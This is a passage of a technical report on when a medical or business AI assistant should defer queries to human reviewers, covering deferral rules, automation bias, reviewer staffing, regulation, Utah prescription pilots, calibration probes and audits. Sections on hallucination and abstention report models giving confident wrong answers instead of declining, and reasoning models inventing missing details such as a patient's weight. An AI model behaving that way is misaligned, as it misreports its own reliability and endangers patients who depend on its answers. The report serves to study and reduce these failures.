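Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, define the value of support as the probability that asking for help would materially improve the answer. For questions with a definite answer, this is the probability that the model is wrong alone and right with help. They prove that the best rule asks for help whenever this value is above a threshold. Ranking queries by this value can give a different order from ranking them by the model's confidence. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being wrong about a rare drug interaction, but the staff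 on duty would fix only one in ten such errors. The value of help is then 4%. If the model has a 15% chance of being wrong on a dosing query, and a pharmacist would fix four fifths of those errors, the value is 12%. A confidence threshold would defer the interaction query first, although help is three times as likely to correct the answer to the dosing query.

Their algorithm learns its threshold for asking for help while in use. It asks whenever the estimated value of help exceeds the threshold. Otherwise it asks with a small fixed probability, because the system can find out whether help would have mattered only if it asks. The threshold drops sharply when one of these random requests helps, and rises slightly when a request above the threshold helps. The algorithm was tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task, including one in which a medical assistant gathers more information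 about a patient. It asked for help much less often than the model did when deciding for itself, and missed about as many useful chances to ask, or fewer.

The value of support has a weakness that matters for hospitals. For questions with a definite answer, it counts the wrong answers that help fixes but not the right answers that help makes wrong. By that measure, the pharmacist who fixed eight answers and spoiled eight was useful 8% of the time. Anyone who deploys the method should subtract the spoiled answers from the fixed ones.

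CoDoC (Dvijotham et al., 2023) is an early medical example of this approach working with real clinicians' decisions. It learns from past cases which AI scores mark the cases where clinicians were more accurate than the AI. On records from breast cancer screening in the UK, it cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers than the usual two readers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. The task was a yes-or-no question with a numerical score, thousands of recorded opinions and known outcomes, and CoDoC was not used in the patients' care. An assistant that answers typed questions would start without such records, but a hospital could collect them from the first deferred query onward.

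### Physicians and models on the same cases

The condition for deferring to humans has become harder to meet in diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a coordinating program that simulates a panel of clinical experts. The system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, then orders tests, reviews the results and orders more if needed.

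| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system scored 80% and physicians 47% on a separate set of more typical emergency cases. This comparison is more relevant to a hospital's everyday work than the one using the journal's cases, which are deliberately unusual and which few general physicians would expect to solve alone.

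If a hospital deferred these cases to a general physician who started from scratch, it would usually get a worse diagnosis. The study doesn't show what would happen if the physician reviewed the system's diagnosis, because Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians who worked separately from it. The comparison also left out specialist teams, whom a hospital would call for cases this hard. The cases were simulated, and the score measures diagnosis, not treatment. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients would interact with the system and physicians would independently assess the same patients.

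Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a smaller gap in an earlier emergency study, where an OpenAI model that read patients' histories gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers a study by Rao and colleagues in which leading models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A reviewer may therefore add more by asking what else could be wrong with the patient than by checking the final diagnosis.

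Giving physicians access to a better model doesn't automatically make them as good as the model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians mostly failed to benefit from its advice, which is worrying for a policy that relies on people to tell good drafts from bad ones. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one wouldn't necessarily change how physicians use advice.

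### What a person can add

The comparisons above give the physician and the model the same information, which is rarely the case in a hospital. A physician there can press on an abdomen, notice that a patient is confused, or hear that a cough has changed. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the model in the emergency study worked from text alone, while clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Only a reviewer who can see the patient has this advantage, since a physician who reviews queries remotely gets the same text as the model.

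A person can also fill gaps in the query, though software that asks questions and orders tests, as MAI-DxO does, can fill some of them. For the metformin query, the assistant could ask the nurse for the latest kidney result before deciding whether to defer, which takes much less work than a review. But the software gets only the information it requests, while a pharmacist may remember something nobody would have thought to ask about, such as that this patient stopped taking tablets last winter.

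The last reason for human review is responsibility. A named physician who approves a treatment plan can explain it to the patient and answer to a licensing board. This is valuable even when the review doesn't improve accuracy, but a hospital that wants review for this reason shouldn't also count it as a check that catches errors. There are also other ways to assign responsibility. Utah has an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves every legal remedy that patients harmed by the AI would otherwise have against the company.

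*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi et al., 2025) describes a version of Google's AMIE system that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. AMIE writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a primary care physician edits the draft and decides what to tell the patient. In 60 scenarios played by actors, this process led to better final decisions than having nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other physicians do the interviews under the same restriction. Oversight also took physicians less time than a full consultation.

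This is the best evidence that review of AI drafts can work, and it is closer to the treatment query than the diagnostic contests are. The comparison probably favors the AI, because clinicians don't normally work under a ban on giving advice during the interview. The experiment tested the whole arrangement, so it doesn't show how often the supervising physicians caught a wrong draft.

### Approving what the machine suggests

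Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when evidence against it is available. In the cost rule for thresholds, this bias lowers the share of wrong answers that a reviewer corrects.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic reasoning score averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with correct recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the planted errors lowered scores by about 23 points on each of the other three. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which evidently didn't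 protect them from the errors.

The experiment compares physicians who got good advice with physicians who got planted errors, and it has no group without advice. Part of the gap therefore reflects the benefit of good advice rather than harm from trusting the errors. The size of the bias is uncertain, but a hospital can't assume that a trained physician will notice a wrong draft.

Fluent writing makes the problem worse. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning-heavy queries produce the longest drafts. The treatment plan for the patient with three illnesses will include several paragraphs of plausible argument, and a reviewer with six minutes has to find the one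 faulty step.

### What the reviewer should see

A deployer can show the reviewer the draft answer, the self-report, both or neither. Showing the draft can make review faster and sometimes more accurate. Suppose a physician working alone gets 80% of deferred queries right, but when shown a draft, keeps 95% of the right drafts and corrects half of the wrong ones.

| Share of drafts that are right | Right after review with the draft | Right without the draft |
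|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 80% |
| 70% | 81.5% | 80% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 80% |

With these made-up figures, showing the reviewer the model's draft improves the result only if at least two thirds of the drafts are right. But deferral selects the drafts that are most likely to be wrong, so a model that is right on 90% of all queries may be right on only half of those it defers. The argument for hiding flagged drafts from the reviewer therefore gets stronger as the self-reports get better at finding errors.

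An intermediate option is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the draft. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that this and similar measures reduced people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so reviewers will probably look for ways around them. The order may matter less in diagnosis. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested 70 clinicians, who scored 85% when they saw an AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with ordinary references. The difference between the two orders could be chance. The AI alone scored about 90%, so the clinicians had few wrong suggestions to resist, and answering first should help more when drafts are poor.

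The model's self-reported rating is of little use to the reviewer. If the software deferred the query because of a low rating, the reviewer already knows that the model was unsure, and the difference between a 4 and a 5 adds almost nothing. If the software deferred the query because of its type, the rating may be a 9, and showing it encourages the reviewer to approve the draft based on a number that the hospital didn't trust.

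A short reason for the deferral, such as "kidney failure in record, dose requested", is more helpful because it shows the pharmacist where to look without suggesting an answer. Showing the passages that the draft relies on also helps, because the pharmacist can check a quotation from a drug label much faster than a line of reasoning.

For routine, low-harm queries where most drafts are right, the deployer should show the reviewer the draft and its sources. For high-harm queries, and for any group where fewer than about two thirds of drafts are right, the reviewer should answer before seeing the draft. The exact cutoff depends on how often reviewers catch wrong drafts, which the deployer can measure by adding known wrong drafts to the queue and stopping them before they reach a user. This test takes little work and replaces the policy's least reliable assumption with a measurement. If reviewers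 catch 35 of 50 planted drafts, the catch rate is 70%, give or take about 13 points.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a hospital group's assistant gets 10,000 queries a day and defers 30% of them to human reviewers. At six minutes each, the 3,000 reviews take 300 hours. A reviewer who works six productive hours per shift can do 60, so the group needs 50 reviewers on duty every day. If each works five days a week, the group must employ 70, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. Every additional percentage point of deferral adds 10 hours of work a day, or nearly two reviewers on duty.

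Even a small shortage of reviewers quickly creates a backlog. With 45 reviewers on duty, the team finishes 2,700 reviews a day and leaves 300 undone. After five days, 1,500 queries are waiting, and a new one at the back of the line will wait more than half a working day.

Queues also form when there is enough staff on average, because queries arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Consider a specialist pharmacist who alone handles all queries about children's doses. If queries arrive at random and review times vary in the way that simple queueing models assume, the average wait is:

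wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average review time

Here *u* is the share of time the pharmacist is busy. With six-minute reviews, the average wait is 24 minutes when the pharmacist is busy 80% of the time, 54 minutes at 90% and almost two hours at 95%. The pharmacist's idle time keeps the wait short, so a manager who fills it with more work will make the wait longer. A large pool of general reviewers can run at a higher load with shorter waits, which is a reason to have few narrow specialist queues.

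Handling urgent queries first removes most of the danger and delays the others only slightly. If the pharmacist is busy 90% of the time and one query in ten is urgent, putting the urgent ones at the front cuts their average wait from 54 minutes to about 6 and raises the average for the rest from 54 to about 59. The software needs to label queries by urgency as well as type, because a simple factual query about an overdose can be the most urgent one in the queue. It also needs to page someone when a query has waited past a set limit, because releasing the model's draft automatically would defeat the purpose of deferring the query.

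A backlog also pressures people to review faster. To keep up, the 45 reviewers would have 5.4 minutes per query instead of 6, and much less on a bad day. Approving a draft is the quickest way to finish a review, so time pressure and automation bias both make approval more likely. If 600 of the 3,000 drafts are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of them let 120 through. Tired reviewers who catch 60% let 240 through, while the dashboard would show the queue shrinking.

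When reviewers can't keep up, the deployer should accept more answers without review where a mistake would do little harm, such as staff rota changes, so that reviewers have time for the rest. Kiyani and colleagues' value of support is a good way to choose which answers to accept, because it ranks reviews lowest when they wouldn't change the answer.

### When the law requires a person

Some laws require human involvement however confident the model is. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and they should stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

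These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each answer. A hospital could comply while letting a system release some answers without human review, provided trained staff can monitor and overrule it. A process in which reviewers approve every answer after ten seconds would be harder to defend.

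Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The rule probably doesn't cover a nurse who looks up a dose and then decides whether to give it, but it could cover an automatic refusal of treatment.

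US states have written stricter rules for insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional may make that judgement. A Texas law in force since September 2025 bars automated systems from making such adverse decisions, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial personally.

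An insurer can't satisfy these laws just by sorting queries into factual and reasoning-heavy ones. "Does this plan cover knee scans?" is a lookup, but if the reply refuses a particular patient a scan as unnecessary, a professional has to make that decision. Because the duty depends on the answer, the software also has to check the draft reply and send every proposed refusal to a person, even one rated 10.

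### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's AI system for renewing prescriptions, now operating in Utah, is designed to move from full human review to partial review. It handles 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

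JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a plan for clinicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before Doctronic's AI may approve more in that class on its own, with sampling and audits afterwards. About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The state said in its status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit at that point. Where the AI and the clinicians disagreed, Doctronic's analysis rated the risk as minor to moderate at most.

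A second pilot, run by Legion Health, has published its triggers for escalation. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI immediately passes the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. These triggers are facts about the patient, and a regulator can inspect them more easily than a threshold on the model's self-reported confidence. They resemble the fixed list of high-harm cases that a hospital would check before running its classifier.

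Legion must also exceed a 98% rate of agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before the pharmacy gets the prescription, and 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. The first test allows at most four disagreements, so an AI whose recommendations physicians would reject 3% of the time has about a one in eight chance of passing it. That AI would almost certainly fail the second test, but only after patients had received the drugs.

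Automation bias could make both tests unreliable. Suppose the AI is wrong on 12 of the first 250 requests, and physicians who see its recommendation first notice only four of the errors. The agreement rate is then 98.4%, which passes, although almost 5% of the recommendations were wrong. Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only when physicians decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot on different grounds and urged the state to suspend it. The board argued that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The state replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). This addresses the concern about immediate safety, but it doesn't show that the physician has what they need to assess the patient.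 In its May *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

The disagreement is partly about what kind of query a prescription renewal is. Software can answer the factual questions well: whether a valid prescription exists and whether the drug is on the permitted list. Deciding whether the patient should still be taking the drug is reasoning-heavy, and may depend on a blood test that nobody has ordered yet. The board thinks every renewal includes that decision. If it is right, an AI that answers only the factual questions could agree with a hurried physician almost every time and still leave patients on the wrong drug.

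In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). A first prescription requires a diagnosis and a choice between treatments, so these pilots would give the AI decisions that routing by task type reserves for people.

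## Accepting factual answers without review

A factual answer that clears its threshold goes straight to the user without review. A wrong one can do as much harm as a bad judgement. If the assistant adds a zero to a metformin dose, a nurse may give ten times the correct dose. An analyst who is given last year's revenue figure by mistake may base a valuation on it. These users are unlikely to catch the error because they didn't know the answer when they asked.

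Accepted answers can cause more harm than deferred ones. In the earlier example of a hospital group with 10,000 queries a day, reviewers got 3,000 drafts, 600 of them wrong, and let 120 errors through. If the other 7,000 answers are 96% accurate, 280 wrong answers reach users without review. Halving that number would prevent 140 errors, while making the reviewers perfect would prevent 120.

### How often models guess

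Models sometimes guess wrongly when they could have declined to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall across many topics, measures this with a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort, and Carbon ran at high effort, the most it offers.

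A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer, instead of an "I don't know", to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. It isn't the share of all the model's answers that are wrong. The table shows what the rates would mean if each model got 60 of 100 questions right. That figure is made up, and the models' real scores differ.

| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Share of given answers that are right |
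|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 23.6 | 16.4 | 72% |
| 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 75% |
| 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 4.4 | 35.6 | 93% |
| 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 1.6 | 38.4 | 97% |

A model with a low hallucination rate can still give poor answers. Suppose a model knows only 20 of 100 facts and has a rate of 11%. It gives wrong answers on about 9 of the other 80, so only 69% of its answers are right. A model that knows 67 of the facts and has a rate of 59% does better, at 77%. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, and it belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would be a poor choice for factual questions. A deployer therefore needs to know a model's accuracy as well as its rate. A model can do well on both. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on a general index of ability, partly because it hallucinated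 less.

The rate describes the model's decision to answer, while the policy relies on software that reads the confidence the model reports. A model that guesses often may still give its guesses low confidence, and the threshold would stop them. But frequent guessing leaves more errors for the threshold to catch. If a hospital set its threshold for a model that rarely guesses and then switched to one that guesses often, it could release many more wrong doses without changing anything else.

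### High confidence in wrong facts

The threshold fails when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two open reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of four factual sets, asking each question ten times. They compared the models' stated confidence with the output of a probe, trained only on TriviaQA, of the hidden state at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

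| Questions | Answers right | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-Open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across both models, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower. It also ranked answers better. On EntityQuestions, a set of short questions about particular people, places and things, Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

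In one case, Qwen answered with 85% stated confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer was Glasgow. The probe estimated a 66.5% chance that York was correct. An 80% threshold would accept the answer based on Qwen's stated confidence but hold it back based on the probe's estimate, although that estimate was still above 50%.

The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer reliably. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked them with an AUROC of only about 0.65. If the assistant gives a dose as 500 mg in one run and 5,000 mg in the next, the probe may not reveal which is right. The software can still use the probe to detect that the model is unreliable on this dose, which is enough reason to defer. The probe's scores also lost calibration on mathematics problems, so a threshold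 set on factual questions shouldn't be used for calculations.

A probe needs access to the model's hidden states, which users of commercial models lack. Xi and colleagues offer a workaround for open models. They replaced the confidence stated in the model's sample answers with the probe's score, then trained a model on the edited text. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. They also found that Qwen gave no usable rating for 28% of its NQ-Open answers. The software should treat a missing rating as a low one.

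### Repeated answers that share an error

A deployer without access to a model's hidden states might ask the question several times and release the answer only if every sample agrees. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. After each answer from DeepSeek Flash or Claude Sonnet 5, they sampled three more. All three agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Releasing unanimous answers would have let through 6 of the 17 errors and required generating four answers per question instead of one.

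Stated confidence did much better than agreement, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. Averaging the two signals gave no reliable gain. However, each model made fewer than ten errors, which is very little evidence.

Those AUROCs for stated confidence are far higher than the 0.606 and 0.703 that Kale found on questions from the same trivia set. Marking may explain part of the difference, because a correct answer given with high confidence looks like overconfidence if it is marked wrong. Meyer and colleagues read every answer that automatic matching had marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were right. One of these answers was "Hazell", where the answer key had "James Hazell".

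Without the corrections, 13 of DeepSeek's answers would have been marked wrong, including four that were correct. If those four had the confidence of typical correct answers, their AUROC would be about 0.5, and we estimate that the overall AUROC would fall from 0.956 to about 0.82. Studies that mark factual answers automatically may therefore underestimate how well self-reports work on factual questions. A deployer testing its own system should have a person read every answer that the software marks wrong.

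### Facts the model has rarely seen

General trivia is the kind of fact that appears most in models' training data. Kale had three native speakers of Marathi, a language of western India, write 201 questions about local events covered in the Marathi press, such as where in the city of Nashik a tribunal had halted tree felling. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated their chances of being right before answering, their ECEs were 0.421 and 0.378. Their AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.56, hardly better than chance.

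Ratings given after the answer, which the policy uses, were better calibrated but still poor, with ECEs of 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude, compared with 0.194 and 0.077 on English trivia. Language wasn't the main problem, because translating the English questions into Marathi changed the ECE by at most about 0.05. Kale cautions that the local questions also differed from the translated ones in other ways, so thin coverage in the training data may not explain the whole gap.

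A hospital has many local facts, such as which antibiotic its policy recommends first, which strengths of a drug its pharmacy stocks, or whom to page at night. A model's training data may include the standard metformin dose thousands of times but not the hospital's antibiotic policy. A router would label questions about either as factual, and the same threshold would apply. It is safer to give questions about local facts their own label and release an answer only when it comes from the hospital's documents.

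### Queries with no right answer as asked

Other queries look like simple lookups but have a flaw that makes any direct answer wrong. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models on them. Three of their categories matter most for factual queries:

- A question with a *false premise* assumes something untrue. A nurse might ask how long to wait before the second dose of a drug that patients take only once.
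- An *underspecified* question leaves out a detail that the answer depends on. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight.
- A *stale* question had a right answer when the model was trained, but the answer has changed since, as when a regulator lowers a maximum dose.

The models often gave a definite answer anyway. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with patient details left out, they almost never abstained. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones.

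Training a model to reason made this worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the ordinary models they were built on. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average and often invented the missing detail. Sometimes the uncertainty appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. An average from two models is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but the drop appeared on every dataset.

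Later results on other models are more encouraging. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five small reasoning models on mathematics problems that had no solution, often because a condition was missing. The models were told to reply "I don't know" to such problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so 17% of the time on hard problems and 31% on simpler word problems, while the newer Qwen3-14B did so 54% and 82% of the time. For most of the models, probes of the hidden states at the end of the reasoning distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy, so the models often had the information they needed to decline. When Liu and colleagues monitored that signal and prompted the model to stop, Qwen3-14B declined 78% of the hard unsolvable problems, and its accuracy on solvable ones fell by only 1.5 points. Neither study includes the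 large models released in 2026, and a mathematics problem with a missing condition only roughly resembles a dosing query with a missing weight.

These findings complicate the earlier advice to turn on reasoning for factual queries. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improves self-reports, but they tested questions that have an answer. If a dosing query omits the patient's weight, a reasoning model may assume one, calculate correctly and report high confidence in the result. The software can prevent this by checking for missing information before it sends the query to the model. A dosing form might require a weight for every child and a recent kidney function result for every drug that the kidneys clear. A system prompt that describes when not to answer is also very easy to add, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that one increased abstention without causing many more refusals of answerable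 questions.

### Rewarding the model for declining

The easiest way to guard against guessing on ordinary facts is also to add a few lines to the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence rating and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The points existed only in the prompt, and no training took place.

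When a model declined a question, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway, to check whether it was declining mainly the questions it would have got wrong or declining questions regardless of whether it knew the answer. On PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right.

The table shows the error rate among the answers each model gave. For the last column, software ranked the same model's answers by stated confidence and released as many as I-CALM did.

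| Model | Ordinary prompt | I-CALM | Coverage with I-CALM | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 35.5% | 56.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 32.2% | 70.6% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 51.5% | 44.7% | 57.1% |

The prompt removed many errors, but the models didn't follow the payoffs exactly. With these payoffs, answering earns more than declining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. If a model had applied that rule correctly, at least 70% of its answers would have been right, but only 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's were. It earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by never answering.

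The penalty itself had very little effect. In a version without the five principles, raising it from 1 point to 100 changed the share of errors that GPT-5 mini avoided from 48% to 47%. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%, but the model also declined about a third of the questions it would have got right. Rewarding "I don't know" in the prompt is therefore a better way to reduce guessing than increasing the penalty.

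The confidence rating is also worth keeping, because GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions without it. Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain was even less predictable, with GPT-5 mini answering 29% of the questions and Llama 0.2%.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold in software costs more than a prompt because the deployer has to pay an expert to mark answers, but it worked slightly better for GPT-5 mini and can come with a guarantee on the error rate. Zong and colleagues describe one such rule. For each candidate threshold, the deployer counts the errors among the marked answers that would have passed and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. The deployer then picks the lowest threshold whose limit is below the acceptable error rate. The calculation has to be stricter when there are more candidates, because testing more thresholds makes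 it more likely that one qualifies by chance.

For example, a hospital might want to be 95% sure that no more than 2% of its accepted answers are wrong. If it tests a single threshold, it needs 149 marked answers above that threshold with no errors, or 263 if it tests ten thresholds. Both numbers rise if the sample contains an error. The guarantee covers only queries like those in the sample, so it would no longer apply if the hospital opened a children's ward.

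A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed but reworded the request for confidence, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. The expert should therefore mark answers that the model rated in response to the exact wording the hospital will use.

### Checking the answer against a source

A model can learn a wrong fact so thoroughly that no confidence threshold will catch it. Software can still catch the error by looking up the relevant entry in a source such as a drug reference or a company's filed accounts, and releasing the answer only if the two match.

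A language model can compare claims with a source, but it makes mistakes. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims about 20 people and had Claude Sonnet 5 compare each one with the person's Wikipedia article. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted, but when the researchers read those 20, they found that the articles contradicted only five.

The cost rule suggests that a check can be useful even with three false alarms for every real error. If a review costs 10 and an error costs 100, reviewing the 20 claims costs 200 and prevents losses of 500. The five false claims had an average confidence of 83%, and one was at 90% or above, so several would have passed a lenient threshold. The experiment doesn't show how many errors the check missed, because the researchers read only the claims it had marked as contradicted.

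Software can often check doses and revenue figures without a language model's judgement. For doses, it can compare the amount, unit, route and frequency in a structured drug database with those in the answer. For revenue, it should also compare the currency and year, since last year's figure would appear in a real filing too. If the database lists a dose per kilogram and the query gives no weight, the comparison fails and the query goes to a pharmacist, so the check also catches some underspecified questions.

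When the model's answer doesn't match the source, the system should send the query to a person and never overwrite the answer automatically, because the source may be wrong. The trivia set's answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was right. A match doesn't prove that the answer is right either, since the standard metformin dose could match the source and still be wrong for a patient with kidney failure.

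Suppose the hospital group's reference covers 80% of its 7,000 accepted answers, and that on those the check catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the right answers. It would then catch about 202 of the 280 daily errors and flag 161 right answers. The 363 extra reviews would keep six reviewers busy. At $10 a review, catching each error would cost about $18, well below the cost of a typical error if that is $200.

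### Facts that always go to a person

The most expensive safeguard is always sending a fixed list of high-harm queries to a person. The source check helps decide which facts belong on that list. In the example, about 0.4% of the answers that pass the check are still wrong, so a $10 review of one is worth it only if an error would cost more than about $2,300. For facts that the reference doesn't cover, 4% of the answers are wrong, so a review is worth it if an error would cost more than $250. These figures assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

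A list based on these limits would be short but strict. A hospital would include insulin and methotrexate, which arthritis patients take once a week and which can kill them if they take it daily. A bank would include account numbers for payments and any figure that goes into a regulatory filing. Each entry should name a specific fact or drug, because if entries are vaguer, staff will add "anything important" until the list covers half the queries.

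The software has to check both the query and the draft answer against the list. A nurse who asks what the rheumatology clinic usually prescribes hasn't typed "methotrexate", but the answer may contain it. The list also needs brand names and common misspellings. As with other high-harm queries, the reviewer should answer before seeing the draft. If 2% of the accepted answers involve a match, this adds 140 reviews a day, enough work for a little over two reviewers. Errors in the other 98% can still go unnoticed unless someone audits a random sample.

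## Watching the system in use

A routing policy can work well at launch and get worse afterwards. The software automatically collects some figures, such as how many queries it defers, but most faults don't show up in them, so the deployer has to look for those faults separately.

### Errors in answers that nobody reviews

Reviewers see only the queries that the software defers. If they correct one draft in five, the deployer learns how often the model is wrong on deferred queries but nothing about the answers that went straight to nurses. The error rate among those answers could be 1% or 10%, and the reviewers' correction rate would be the same. The deployer can't learn that error rate from complaints either, since users seldom notice a wrong answer.

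The remedy is an audit in which software selects released answers at random and an expert answers each query before seeing the model's answer. An expert who instead chose answers that looked odd would find more errors but could not use them to estimate the error rate.

Suppose the expert checks 300 answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. The deployer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The rule of three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of answers checked. Any errors in the sample raise the limit.

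| Errors found in 300 answers | Upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

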